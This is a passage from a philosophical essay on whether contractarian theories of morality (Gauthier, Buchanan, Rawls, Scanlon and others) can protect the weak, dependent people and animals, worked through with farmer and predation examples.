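Constrained maximizers can be charitable to people who give nothing back. In *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, Gauthier's critic Sobel (1996) points out that Gauthier's definition does not require them to exclude straightforward maximizers from the benefits of cooperation. By the same reasoning, the farmers could keep their bargain with each other and also feed their neighbour, though they would still owe him nothing.

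Gauthier isn't trying to match his theory to common moral convictions, which he suspects may be a "ragbag" with no single rationale, so he would not share most people's view that excluding disabled people proves something is wrong with the theory. How much the exclusion should trouble him depends on how much of morality he means to explain. In the lectures he writes that moral theory "will be, or at least will include", the study of principles for cooperation. If moral theory only includes that study, his theory is incomplete and people could owe duties to the weak on some other ground, but if cooperation is all there is to morality, nobody owes the weak anything.

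### Consent or power?

Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, rejects the common explanation that animals, infants and some disabled people are excluded because they cannot make agreements. Gauthier's contract is hypothetical. Contractarians ask which rules people would rationally accept, and one can ask that about a being that is unable to accept anything. It may be hard to know what such a being wants, but every moral theory that takes account of its interests has the same difficulty.

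Two versions of the farmers' neighbour support Eggers's point. In one, he is intelligent, articulate and eager to sign a contract, but he has nothing to offer, so he gets no grain. In the other, he cannot understand what a contract is, but he helps with the harvest when the farmers have fed him and stays away when they haven't, so they have good reason to feed him. Whether he gets fed depends on his power to affect the farmers and depends little on his ability to consent.

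Contractarians imagine away a person's inability to reason but not his inability to plough, and one could ask why they treat the two differently. Their best answer is that they want to give real farmers a reason to comply, and farmers get no grain from imaginary ploughing. But imaginary self-control doesn't protect their fields either, so a person's actual capacities matter again when the question is whether he can keep to the rules.

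Eggers draws on the German contractarian Peter Stemmer, who holds that others will take account of a being in their agreement only if it has interests, power and reason. Eggers thinks that power matters most, and that reason matters mainly because a being that cannot control its behaviour has nothing reliable to offer. He also thinks that very little reason is enough. A horse that treats people well when they treat it well might qualify, although Gauthier denies that people cooperate with horses. Eggers rejects Stemmer's assumption that the parties must want the same things. If one man wants his neighbour's cherries and the neighbour wants his pears, they have an excellent basis for a deal.

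Eggers is therefore right that hypothetical agreement does not by itself exclude people who cannot consent. But many of these people also have little power over others, so this helps only some of them.

He is more hopeful about dropping the assumption that the parties don't care about each other. In a 1988 reply to his critics, Gauthier said his approach was compatible with the parties caring about each other. Eggers suspects that contractarians exclude such concern partly to get a stronger justification and partly because it makes the outcome of the bargain hard to predict. If parents and pet owners could bargain with their attachments in mind, they could use their bargaining power to get protection for those they love.

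If the second farmer values a sack in the neighbour's hands exactly as much as a sack in his own, the farmers still settle on 6 and 4, and whatever the neighbour eats comes out of the second farmer's 4. The second farmer might also get the first to leave the neighbour's hen alone, but only by offering something the first farmer values more than the hen. So the people who care about the weak have to give up something of their own to protect them, and how much protection they can secure depends on how many of them there are and how badly everyone else needs their cooperation. The neighbour would also be no more secure than Bob's dog Rosko. Eggers accepts that how much protection the weak would get is an empirical question, and he expects some conflict with ordinary morality to remain.

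### Gauthier's later revisions

Gauthier kept revising the theory for decades. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's 2022 collection of the same name, describes how Gauthier came to reject the idea that an act is rational only if it maximizes the agent's own payoff. In later papers such as *Twenty-Five On* (2013), he holds that rational agents in a prisoner's dilemma aim at an outcome that is better for all of them. On this view, cooperating with someone who also cooperates is rational in itself, not just the result of a disposition that was rational to acquire.

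This closes the gap between being honest and acting honestly only for those who accept the new account of rationality. The Foole will ask why he should settle for less than he could get. Gauthier answers that two people who each insist on the most they can get will both end up with less than two who don't. That is true of the pair, but it doesn't explain why the Foole himself should settle for less.

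Gauthier also restated his rule for dividing the gains so that the parties maximize the smallest proportionate gain, which is the fraction of a party's possible benefit that he receives. That fraction is 1 minus his relative concession, so both versions pick the same division when the claims and starting points are the same, and the farmers still get 6 and 4.

In a bigger change, as Hurley explains, Gauthier came to think that a person's own benefit is only one of several sources of reasons. Someone who values his friends only for what he gets out of them is not really a friend, so he misses the benefits of friendship. Gauthier thinks morality is similar, because its benefits are open only to people who treat a promise as a reason to act instead of recalculating each time. He also became more openly critical of existing societies, objecting that in most of them an elite group of men takes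 the largest share of the benefits, which is neither efficient nor fair.

The new account of rationality does not help the neighbour. An outcome in which the farmers have 6 and 4 and he has none is already Pareto-optimal, since they could feed him only by having less themselves. Gauthier also still saw society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. His wider view of reasons is more promising, because caring for a friend or a child can give someone reasons that do not depend on getting anything back. But Gauthier used it mainly to explain why people who already gain from cooperating should keep their agreements with one another.

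## Does banning predation before the bargain protect the weak?

The two farmers each came to the bargain with the grain they could grow alone. But a stronger farmer might come with grain he had taken from the other. If a theory counts what people gain by force as part of their starting position, the parties can rationally agree to something close to slavery.

Suppose two people, Strong and Weak, would have 6 and 4 units of goods if each lived alone. If Strong preys on Weak, Strong has 8 and Weak has 1, and one unit is lost because they spend effort fighting instead of working. If they cooperate, they produce 14 and split the cooperative surplus equally, as both Nash's rule and Gauthier's minimax relative concession require in a case this simple.

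| Starting point | Strong and Weak start with | Surplus | Strong and Weak end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-interaction baseline | 6 and 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 8 and 6 |
| Predation | 8 and 1 | 14 − 9 = 5 | 10.5 and 3.5 |

In the second bargain, Weak accepts less than he had alone, but he still has reason to agree because 3.5 units is better than 1. Strong gains 2.5 units from having preyed on him first.

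### Buchanan's natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) accepted the predatory starting point. He wrote that "we start from here, from where we are", and not from an idealised world whose people have a different history. He wanted to explain how law and property could arise among self-interested people without assuming that they are equal.

In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan imagines two people who live alone on separate islands, and then puts them on the same island. Each can now steal the other's stores and has to guard his own. They adjust how much they produce, guard and steal until neither can do better by changing his own behaviour alone. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from Winston Bush. It may be very unequal, but it is predictable enough for the two to use as a starting point for bargaining.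 Their first contract is a kind of disarmament, in which both cut back on theft and defence. They can agree to this without either accepting that the other has a right to what he holds.

Buchanan gives no special status to the arrangement in which people keep what they produce. Strong and Weak will agree to it only if both prefer it to the natural distribution, and Strong does not, because he gets 8 by preying on Weak and only 6 by working alone. Weak could buy him off with 2 to 3 units, leaving Strong with at least 8 and Weak with at least 1. In Buchanan's own example, the thief is the worse producer, and he agrees to respect the other person's property only after that person has handed over some goods. So people who produce little can do fairly well out of Buchanan's contract if they are good at stealing, but those who can neither produce nor steal have nothing to bargain with.

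If the differences between people are large enough, the strong can kill the weak, or let them work and then seize nearly everything they make. Buchanan says the disarmament contract may then resemble a slave contract. The weak agree to work for the strong, who let them keep a little more than bare subsistence, and both sides gain because they spend less on fighting. He admits this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation of slavery", but he wants his theory to cover every case.

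Meadowcroft (2023) points out in *Exchanges with and without the sword* that Buchanan meant to explain slavery, not justify it. Buchanan said elsewhere that slavery plainly violates basic fairness. But he also thought that people should reform their institutions only with the consent of everyone whose rights would change. Meadowcroft argues that slave owners could then veto abolition, and reformers would have to buy their consent. The British government did compensate slave owners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833. Such a payment may be better than a war, but it rewards the wrongdoers, and if they refuse every offer, the slaves stay enslaved.

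### Masters and slaves

Gauthier replies that slaves would not keep such a contract. Compared with slavery, masters and slaves might both seem to gain from a deal in which the slaves carried on working and the masters gave up chains and guards, which are unpleasant for the slaves and expensive for the masters. But once the chains and guards were gone, Gauthier says, the slaves would walk away. In a passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), he imagines someone who seizes the products of his labour and then proposes a deal. "I may be compelled to accept," he writes, "but I will not voluntarily comply."

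Buchanan answered him in 1988, arguing, as Meadowcroft reports, that the slave usually has no independent life to go back to because the master is still there. "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" Buchanan applied this even when being captured by the master was the only reason the slave could not live independently.

The disagreement is about what happens to Weak if he leaves. Under the unfair bargain he has 3.5. He should leave if Strong would then leave him alone, since he would have 4, but he should stay if Strong would catch him and prey on him again, since he would have only 1. Gauthier's slaves leave because their masters have already given up the means of stopping them. Buchanan's master has kept those means, and Gauthier has not shown that a slave in that position has reason to resist.

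Buchanan is less convincing when he concludes that the slave is not coerced. By that standard, a kidnapper could stop coercing his victim by making escape impossible. Meadowcroft proposes asking instead whether people would stay in an arrangement if they were free to leave it. This is a much better test of consent, but it gives a master no selfish reason to free his slaves.

### The Lockean proviso

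Gauthier deals with the problem by ruling out gains from predation before the bargain begins. He adapts his rule from John Locke, who thought people could take unowned land if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read this to mean that nobody's acquisitions should make others worse off. Gauthier extends the idea from acquiring property to interaction in general.

Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes two main versions of Gauthier's Lockean proviso. One forbids making other people worse off "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". The other "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". In both, Gauthier measures better and worse against the other party's absence:

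- A worsens B's situation if B would have done better without A.
- A betters his own situation through B if A does better than he would have done without B.

A person breaks the second version only if he makes himself better off and someone else worse off. Strong does both when he preys on Weak, since he has 8 instead of 6 and Weak has 1 instead of 4. The proviso therefore puts them back at 6 and 4 before they bargain, and the bargain gives them 8 and 6.

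Gauthier also distinguishes worsening someone's situation from failing to improve it. The farmers worsen their neighbour's situation if they eat his hen, but not if they let him starve in a bad winter, because he would have starved without them. The proviso also allows some real harms. In one of Gauthier's examples, a man upstream dumps waste in the river and kills many of the fish that a man downstream depends on. He worsens the downstream man's situation but gains nothing from the downstream man's presence, since he would have used the river the same way if nobody had lived downstream. Gauthier therefore thinks he has not taken advantage of anyone.

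Gauthier derives rights from the proviso. Anyone living alone could use his own body and skills, but nobody else's. If Strong forces Weak to work for him, Strong gains something he would not have had alone, and Weak loses the use of his own powers. Each person therefore has an exclusive right to his own powers. Someone who takes another's crop must also compensate the grower fully for his loss, though he need not pay the market price. People may claim land if this leaves nobody worse off than before.

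*Liberties, Not Rights*, a paper on Gauthier's and Nozick's theories of property, argues that their principles give people wide freedom to use things but few rights to stop others from interfering. If that is correct, Weak's claim to his 4 units is less secure than Gauthier supposes.

### Would the strong accept the proviso?

Gauthier's main reason for the proviso is that rational people will not willingly keep a bargain that starts from predation, so anyone who wants willing partners has to give predation up. The strength of this reason depends on how much a person would lose by managing without willing partners.

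Suppose Strong has to pay guards to hold Weak to the unfair bargain. He then keeps 10.5 minus their cost, compared with 8 under the fair bargain, so the fair bargain is better for him only if the guards cost more than 2.5. Even then, he gains nothing over refusing any bargain and continuing to prey on Weak, which also gives him 8. If predation gave him 9, he would reject the fair bargain even if he knew that Weak would never keep an unfair one.

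So Gauthier has a good argument against forced labour when the work is hard to supervise or the workers can easily run away or sabotage it. The argument is much weaker when the strong can watch and punish the weak with little effort.

Gauthier accepts part of this. He says cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable and depends on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and unequal technology. But slave societies with this kind of support have lasted for centuries, which was probably long enough to serve the interests of most slave owners.

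Gauthier also distinguishes willing compliance from acquiescence, putting up with an unfair deal because it is better than nothing. *24. Morals by Agreement* gives the example of South Africa, where people could end apartheid without first undoing every act of colonialism. The post also notes that Gauthier applies the proviso only between equals, because he admits that coercion can be advantageous among unequals. This is a large concession, because people with equal power can already defend themselves fairly well.

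### Does the proviso smuggle in morality?

Gauthier wants to derive morality from rational self-interest, but the proviso already looks like a moral rule. Lehning finds it odd that a book about morals by agreement contains rights that nobody agreed to. Gauthier explicitly treats rights as the starting point of the agreement, not its outcome. Lehning thinks the theory would be stronger with two agreements, one to settle what rights people have and another to divide the surplus.

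Gauthier has a second argument for the proviso, which does not depend on whether victims will comply. He imagines an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible for herself but doesn't know which person in society she is. She might turn out to be Weak, so she would forbid people to gain at one another's expense. Gauthier says she has no concern for others, and that only the conditions of her choice stop her from choosing rules that let her exploit them. But Strong knows he is not Weak, so while this argument may show that the proviso is impartial, it doesn't give him a selfish reason to be impartial.

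In *Providing for Rights* (1988; reprinted in Peter Vallentyne's 1991 collection *Contractarianism and Rational Choice*), Hubin and Lambeth test the proviso in another way, by asking whether it matches what people think justice requires. They approve of starting the bargain from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, but they argue that the proviso identifies those rights badly. Several of their examples concern weak people whom it fails to protect.

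The first version of the proviso lets people do any amount of harm to others to avoid a small loss to themselves. If the only way for Strong to avoid losing a tenth of a unit were to destroy everything Weak had, he would be allowed to. Hubin and Lambeth think the rule needs some requirement of proportion.

A second example involves two slave owners, one cruel and the other even crueller. If the first did not exist, the second would own the first's slaves and treat them worse. The first owner's slaves are therefore better off than they would be without him, so he does not violate the proviso. Gauthier might reply by comparing the slaves' lives with what they would be if there were no slave owners. But he would then have to decide who counts as a slave owner, or a predator more generally, before applying the proviso. That makes it harder to claim that the proviso does not rely on moral judgments.

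Children raise a similar problem. If a father's "absence" means that he never existed, his child would not have existed either, so he could treat the child very badly without leaving it worse off than in his absence. Hubin and Lambeth also describe a father who stunts his children's development and raises them to want only to serve him. His presence satisfies their preferences better than his absence would, so by Gauthier's measure he has not worsened their situation.

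The proviso can also forbid too much. Suppose two competitive farmers live in the same valley. Each would most like to be the better farmer of the two, but would rather farm the valley alone than be the worse one. The better farmer then benefits from having a neighbour, while his own presence leaves that neighbour worse off. Under the proviso, the better farmer would have to compensate his neighbour merely for being good at his job. Gauthier can set this example aside because he assumes that the parties take no interest in how others fare. Hubin and Lambeth reply that even selfish people have reason to care about their relative position, since being richer or stronger than others helps them get what they want.

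Gauthier trusts theory more than moral intuitions, so he could accept some of these results. He would find the case of the slave owners harder to accept, because he introduced the proviso to rule out that kind of exploitation.

### Narveson's defence

Vallentyne's collection also includes essays on the proviso by Peter Danielson and Jan Narveson. Hubin and Lambeth describe both essays as critical of Gauthier's choice of starting point, and contrast them with their own appeal to convictions about justice.

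Narveson still accepts the proviso, but as the first thing rational people would agree on rather than as a limit that binds them before they agree. In Hobbes's state of nature, anyone can be attacked, so everyone gains if they all stop making one another worse off. Narveson, a libertarian, thinks this is the basic rule of morality and that people need no further principle for dividing a social surplus.

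Narveson's defence is a good answer to the charge of smuggling, because the proviso now results from an agreement. But people who have not yet agreed to stop preying on one another can only start from Buchanan's natural distribution. If fighting leaves Strong with 3 units and Weak with 2, both gain from a ban that lets them keep the 6 and 4 they can produce alone. If fighting leaves Strong with 8 and Weak with 1, Strong loses 2 units under the ban and has no reason to accept it. The defence therefore works for people who can do one another serious harm, which is roughly what Hobbes assumed about everyone.

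Gauthier's version of the proviso protects Weak whether or not he can fight back, but Strong may have no selfish reason to accept it. Strong has a selfish reason to accept Narveson's version only if Weak can hurt him.

### People with whom nobody expects to cooperate

Even Gauthier's version does not cover everyone. In a passage that Lehning quotes, he says that each party must have acquired his holdings without taking advantage of other people, and then corrects this to "any other co-operator". The correction follows from his view that people should observe the proviso to make cooperation possible. The farmers do not expect to cooperate with their neighbour, so this gives them no reason to leave him his hen.

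If the proviso did cover him, it would protect only what he could have had without the farmers, which is much less for a person who depends on others than for one who can live alone. Suppose a man would soon die on his own but can work well under someone else's direction. Strong makes him work, takes the 5 units he produces and gives him back 1 to live on. The man is better off than he would be without Strong, so Strong has not violated the proviso. Gauthier's argument for a right to one's own powers does not help the man either. Hubin and Lambeth observe that it assumes that using another person's powers interferes with that person's own use of them, and this man could do almost nothing with his powers alone.

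If Strong needed the man's willing help, they would bargain over the surplus and the man might get half of it. But Strong has no reason to offer him that if he can force the man to work.

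## Do Rawls and Scanlon bring the weak back in?

Gauthier tried to remove force from the starting point and then let people bargain. John Rawls thought bargaining was the wrong way to find fair terms. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) took an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Braithwaite had used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who disturb each other when they play.

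Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, while Luke would rather neither play. Luke therefore suffers more if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls supposes instead that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. By the same reasoning, Matthew may play whenever he likes. Gauthier's proviso would not obviously help Luke, since Matthew gains nothing from Luke's presence and would have played at least as often without him.

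Rawls had results like this in mind when he rejected division by threat advantage. He accepted that threats can settle a dispute, as trial by combat can. But people adopt principles of justice to avoid deciding things by force and cunning, so a principle that rewards force and cunning defeats that purpose. A contractarian could answer that employers and unions routinely settle wages by bargaining power, and that many people think the results fair. Rawls therefore needed to describe a fairer starting point.

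### The original position

In 1958, Rawls's solution was to make people commit to principles in advance. They know who they are, but the principles they propose will also bind them in future circumstances they cannot foresee. Each should choose as if his enemy were going to assign him his place. Someone who was sure of staying strong would have little to fear from this commitment, but Rawls also assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that none could dominate the others.

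In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) relies on ignorance instead. He imagines a meeting, the "original position", where the parties choose principles for their society's main institutions from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but nobody knows his own class, intelligence, strength, aims in life or even his generation. Each still tries to do as well as he can for himself.

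The parties cannot bargain under these conditions. A party who wanted to hold out for better terms would not know which terms were better for him, and neither would a group that wanted to conspire against the rest. Rawls says that any one of the parties, picked at random, could choose for all, because they all have the same information and reason in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, where people know their own sex, race and wealth. Women, and men without enough property, might then rationally give up their political rights for the benefits of living under a government. Everyone could therefore agree to a state run by a small class of propertied white men.

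Rawls argues that his parties would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would also adopt the "difference principle", which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Rawls meant this for a whole economy, but the two farmers can illustrate it. Suppose they get 5 sacks each if they must share equally. If the better farmer may keep more of what he grows, he works harder and they get 7 and 6. If he may keep still more, they get 10 and 5.5. The difference principle selects 7 and 6 because the worse-off farmer gets the most under that arrangement, whatever either farmer could grow alone or threaten to trample.

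Strong may not think he gains from such terms, because he has 8 units when he preys on Weak and an equal share of the 14 they produce together is only 7. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes passages of *Political Liberalism* (1993) in which Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division, not from what people have or can expect in an unjust society. By that measure, Strong has no claim to be compensated for giving up predation.

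Rawls also rejects the no-interaction baseline that Gauthier used. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people develop even their capacities for reason and language only in society, so it makes no sense to ask what they would have had outside it. The better farmer therefore can't start by claiming the 4 sacks he would have grown alone.

### Who is behind the veil?

The veil helps the farmers' neighbour, who grows nothing, only if he is behind it too. It hides which place each party will occupy, but someone must first decide whose places to include. If the two farmers choose alone, neither knows which farmer he is, and they might split the 10 sacks equally between themselves and leave the neighbour with nothing. If all three choose, each has to consider that he may be the neighbour, and an equal division would give each of them three and a third sacks.

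Early in *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that "those who engage in social cooperation" choose the principles together. This seems to leave the neighbour out. Later he gives a more generous test, on which people owe equal justice to all "moral persons", meaning those with the capacity for a conception of their own good and a sense of justice. Anyone above a modest minimum has full standing, and better moral reasoning doesn't give anyone more, just as no point inside a circle is more inside it than another. The capacity need not be developed yet, so infants count.

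By this test, the neighbour has full standing if he can understand fair rules and want to follow them, even if he has no grain and no box of matches. Hume's weak creatures would have full standing on the same condition. Rawls sums up the idea as "Those who can give justice are owed justice." This still requires a kind of reciprocity, but a powerless person can reciprocate by being fair.

Rawls says that the capacity for a sense of justice is enough for standing, but leaves open whether it is necessary. He admits that people who permanently lack it "may present a difficulty" and sets their case aside. Like Hume, he thinks we owe animals compassion and humanity, but he doubts that the contract can be extended to them in a natural way. Other philosophers have since tried to include both groups, for example by having the veil of ignorance hide the parties' species from them or by widening what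 counts as cooperation.

The test is also hard to reconcile with the circumstances of justice, which include the condition that nobody can dominate the rest. Hume's creatures and their masters do not meet that condition. But Rawls's short summary of the circumstances mentions only people who make conflicting claims when goods are moderately scarce. On that version, the creatures could claim justice however weak they were, which seems to fit the rest of his theory better.

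Rawls takes his test of standing from his own description of the parties: the principles apply to beings like the ones who choose them. He concedes that none of this is "literally argument". If he had described the parties as representing every creature that can suffer, the same method would have given animals standing. The agreement in the original position therefore settles what its members owe one another, but it presupposes who the members are.

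### Reasonable rejection

T. M. Scanlon's theory has no veil of ignorance. People know who they are, but they want principles that nobody else with the same aim could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who objects to a principle must compare his burden with the burdens the alternatives would put on others. If every alternative would burden someone else more, his objection fails. Scanlon compares individuals one at a time, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one large one.

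The complaints need not be about welfare. Someone may reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if he could have received the same burden in a fair lottery, because the principle fails to respect him.

Suppose Strong and Weak are considering a ban on predation. Strong would lose 2 units under the ban, but Weak would lose 3 without it. Strong therefore can't reasonably reject the ban. He may threaten to fight, but the threat doesn't increase his loss under the ban, so it adds nothing to his objection.

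This test gives the neighbour a claim to help as well as the right to keep his hen. If the farmers could keep him alive through a bad winter by giving him a sack of grain, he could reasonably reject a principle that let them refuse. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes Scanlon's view that a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave his well-being no weight. On that view, the neighbour could reasonably reject the reasoning behind the farmers' bargain, which gives his well-being no weight.

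People also don't have to earn this protection by cooperating. Scanlon thinks that even those who don't care about justifying themselves to others keep their basic rights, including the right not to be hurt or killed. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, by contrast, pursues her own interest with people she doesn't expect to cooperate.

### Speaking for those who cannot object

A dog cannot assess or reject a principle, but Scanlon suggests that a trustee could do so for beings like dogs. If Jane wanted a principle that let her kick Rosko for fun, she would have to justify it to his trustee, who could object that it would hurt Rosko. The trustee needs no bargaining power to make this objection. Unlike Bob, the trustee can't release Jane from her duty whenever it suits him, because he speaks only for Rosko.

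But someone has to decide which beings get a trustee. One could appoint a trustee for an oak tree or a river, but most people would first want to know whether a tree can be wronged. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals (1)* argue that rational agents who set aside their prior moral beliefs about the standing of animals will not agree to rules that give animals basic rights. If they rely on those beliefs, they may well agree, but then the agreement does not explain why animals have standing.

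In *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, Cook (2015) objects that people who need others to represent them would have only derivative standing, dependent on the concern of those who can make agreements. Cook also thinks that including people only because the rules affect their interests is including them for the wrong kind of reason, since it does not express respect for them as equals. The first objection seems too strong. A child's rights don't depend on the lawyer who speaks for the child in court. The same could be true of a being represented by a trustee, as long as the being had standing before the trustee was appointed.

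Scanlon's other option is to leave animals outside the theory. He says that contractualism covers only "what we owe to each other", which is one part of morality. Derek Parfit quotes him as saying that animals' pain gives us reason to prevent it, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault. The position resembles Hume's, although Scanlon appeals to a reason that people have whether or not they feel sympathy. In a later book, Scanlon acknowledges that narrowing the theory risks making it trivial, a worry he credits to Parfit. If the theory covers only the duties that depend on justification to others, the claim that those duties depend on it is uninformative.

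Critics also call contractualism circular, because it is supposed to explain which acts are wrong, yet a person could reject a principle for permitting wrong acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this well by saying that people object to what a principle does to them, and that wrongness is the result of comparing their objections. But a contractualist can't explain standing as a result of that comparison, because nobody can compare the objections without first knowing whose objections count.

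Contractualists bring the weak back in by assuming that they matter. This is not a special defect of contractualism, because other moral theories start from assumptions too. Utilitarians, for example, simply assume that everyone who can suffer or be happy counts. Contractarians don't need to assume that the weak matter, because they ask only who can help or harm the others.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

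In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry called the two approaches "justice as mutual advantage" and "justice as impartiality". Under the first, people follow the rules because they do better with them than without them, so the terms must reflect what each could get by refusing. Under the second, people follow the rules because they want to act on principles that others could not reasonably reject, and the terms need not reflect bargaining power.

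Barry's contrast shows that a theory can't freely combine the motive of one approach with the terms of the other. If Strong cares only about himself, he will not accept less than the 8 units he can get by predation, so if the rules give him 7, he needs a motive other than self-interest to follow them. Barry thought Rawls had mixed the two approaches by taking Hume's circumstances of justice from a theory of mutual advantage and adding a veil of ignorance that only impartial people would have reason to respect.

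Barry defended impartiality partly on grounds of stability. As Cook puts the argument, citing Barry, people moved only by self-interest will at some point do best by cheating, and they have reason to renegotiate the terms whenever the balance of power changes.

Impartiality gives the neighbour a claim to grain, but it makes it harder to give everyone a reason to respect that claim. Gauthier hoped to give everyone who could gain from cooperation a reason to be moral, whatever they cared about. Barry and Scanlon can give a reason of this kind only to people who already want to justify themselves to others. If Strong has no such wish, he can carry on even while agreeing that Weak could reasonably reject his conduct.

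Near the end of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives an egoist several reasons to become just. An egoist in a just society would have to keep up a tiring pretence, and he couldn't always choose whom he hurt, since his friends also lose when he cheats on his taxes. Rawls admits that some people may still be better off without a sense of justice, and that we can't truthfully tell them it would be good for them. "Their nature is their misfortune," he writes. He adds that others may still punish them for breaking the rules, because each person benefits when everyone else complies.

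These are good answers to a tax cheat. But a sufficiently powerful person doesn't need to pretend, can choose his victims, and has no reason to fear punishment, so the misfortune falls on everyone else. Scanlon's account of blame has the same limit. He thinks that blaming someone is partly a matter of withdrawing trust and friendship, which matters little to a person who doesn't need either.

### Does a moral theory have to persuade the amoralist?

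An amoralist is someone who understands moral claims but doesn't care about them. Contractualists reply that a theory of morality has to explain what makes acts wrong and why this matters to people who care about morality, but doesn't have to convert amoralists. Similarly, a mathematical proof is no worse if someone who doesn't care about the truth ignores it.

Scanlon goes further and denies that reasons depend on a person's desires. Cook explains that, for Scanlon, we have good reason to live with others on terms they can accept, and seeing this reason can move us without any prior desire. On this view, the amoralist has the same reason as everyone else but fails to respond to it. Scanlon accepts, however, that he cannot derive this reason from any deeper fact about human nature or rationality.

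Nicholas Southwood has tried to supply such a foundation. In Cook's account, he argues that moral rules are the ones people would agree on if they deliberated together perfectly, which includes considering the interests of everyone affected. This assumption is less obviously moral than Scanlon's. But Strong may be able to deliberate with Weak and still see no reason to, when he can take what he wants.

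Contractualists can add that a selfish reason would be the wrong kind of reason anyway. If Strong spares Weak only for his own benefit, he doesn't see Weak as someone he could wrong.

Gauthier once held much the same view, but he changed his mind. In *Why Contractarianism?* (1991) he argued that people can already justify what they do by their own aims, without morality. If morality requires them to act against those aims, and no one can show them what they gain by it, they may reasonably ask why they should comply. Telling Strong that he has a reason he fails to see only restates the disagreement.

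The rejoinder is stronger when the powerful are a group. Slave owners often cared a great deal about justifying themselves to one another but felt no need to justify themselves to their slaves. They were not amoralists, and a contractualist can't dismiss them as failing to understand the point of morality. He has to explain why they also owe the slaves a justification, but his theory assumes that they do.

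Contractarians cannot claim an advantage here, though, because Gauthier's theory would not stop Strong either. The two theories differ in what they imply for everyone else. If Gauthier is right, other people cannot appeal to a morality that Strong has reason to accept. If Scanlon is right, Strong wrongs Weak even if he doesn't care about justification, and anyone who does care about it has a reason to take Weak's side. How much that helps Weak depends on how many of these people there are and whether they are strong enough to stop Strong.

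## What can contractarians say about animals?

Weak can at least tell other people that Strong is wronging him, but the neighbour's hen can't complain to anyone, and the farmers have nothing to fear from it if they carry it off and eat it. Hume left animals outside justice, and Gauthier left them outside morality. Some later philosophers have defended the exclusion, while others have tried to use the idea of a contract to end it.

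### Nothing to gain

Narveson (1977), in *Animal Rights*, conceded that people usually give poor reasons for eating animals. They say that animals are stupid, though they would not eat stupid people, or that animals feel no pain, which is plainly false. He argued instead, on contractarian grounds, that an agreement is worth making only if the other side's restraint is valuable and the other side can keep its word. Animals generally meet neither condition. Farmers already get eggs and meat without the hens' consent, and hens cannot promise anything in return for their lives. Narveson concluded that people may deal with animals as their own interests suggest. He would still have the state forbid wanton cruelty and preserve endangered species, but he would let individuals decide whether to eat meat.

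Taylor (2014), in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism*, accepts most of Narveson's reasoning but thinks it gives some animals rights. Taylor asks whether an animal can respond to bad treatment in a way that leaves people worse off than if they had treated it well, including by withholding a benefit. Mosquitoes fail the test because they bite people who spare them as readily as people who swat them. Bees may once have passed, until people found ways to take honey without getting stung. Dogs generally pass, since a starved or beaten dog may stop guarding the house or attack a child.

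The rights Taylor gives animals depend heavily on what people can do to them without consequence. If beatings produced better guard dogs than kindness did, guard dogs would have no right against beatings. On his account, dogs in worthwhile medical experiments have no rights, because a caged dog cannot penalize anyone for hurting it. Cows have rights to food, protection and health care, but not to life. Yet Taylor admits that cows cannot deliberately withhold anything, so it is hard to see how they pass his test for having rights. A farmer feeds his cow for much the same reason that he oils his tractor. Still, Taylor shows that Narveson was too quick to treat all animals alike.

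### Only rational agents

The philosopher Peter Carruthers excludes animals for a different reason. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, Carruthers (1992) argues from contractualism that only rational agents have moral standing in the first instance. He defines a rational agent as a being that can govern its behaviour by general rules and think about what would happen if everyone adopted them. On his view, moral standing doesn't depend on power, and rational Martians would have full standing. Carruthers doesn't deny that animals suffer. In a later essay, also called *The Animals Issue*, he assumes that most animals have beliefs, desires and conscious feelings.

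Rawls's parties choose rules to protect themselves, and even behind the veil of ignorance they know they will be rational agents. Carruthers thinks they therefore have no reason to give rights to beings that are not. Scanlon's version seems more promising for animals, because the people who choose the rules know what they care about, and many care deeply about animals. Carruthers denies that this entitles them to reject rules that ignore animals. He argues that other people care just as deeply about how their neighbours dress, make love and worship, so if strong feeling were enough to reject a rule, almost every rule could be rejected.

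This is a good reason not to give animal lovers a veto, but it leaves open whether an animal's own suffering could count as an objection. Carruthers won't allow animals a trustee, because appointing one would assume that they matter. He adds in the later essay that any rule giving animals standing would burden some people, who would veto it. But Scanlon compares burdens, and paying more for chicken is a much smaller burden than a lifetime in a cage. The objection to higher prices succeeds only if the chicken's burden doesn't count, which is the point in dispute.

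### Feelings and character

Carruthers thinks there are limits on how people may treat animals, and he looks for indirect duties that would explain them. One possible source is property rights, but these protect a dog only from strangers, not from its owner. Another is the feelings of people who care about animals. The owner of a beautiful old building may have a duty not to deface it because many people enjoy it, even though the building has no rights. Similarly, a man who beats his dog in the street wrongs the passers-by who are distressed by it.

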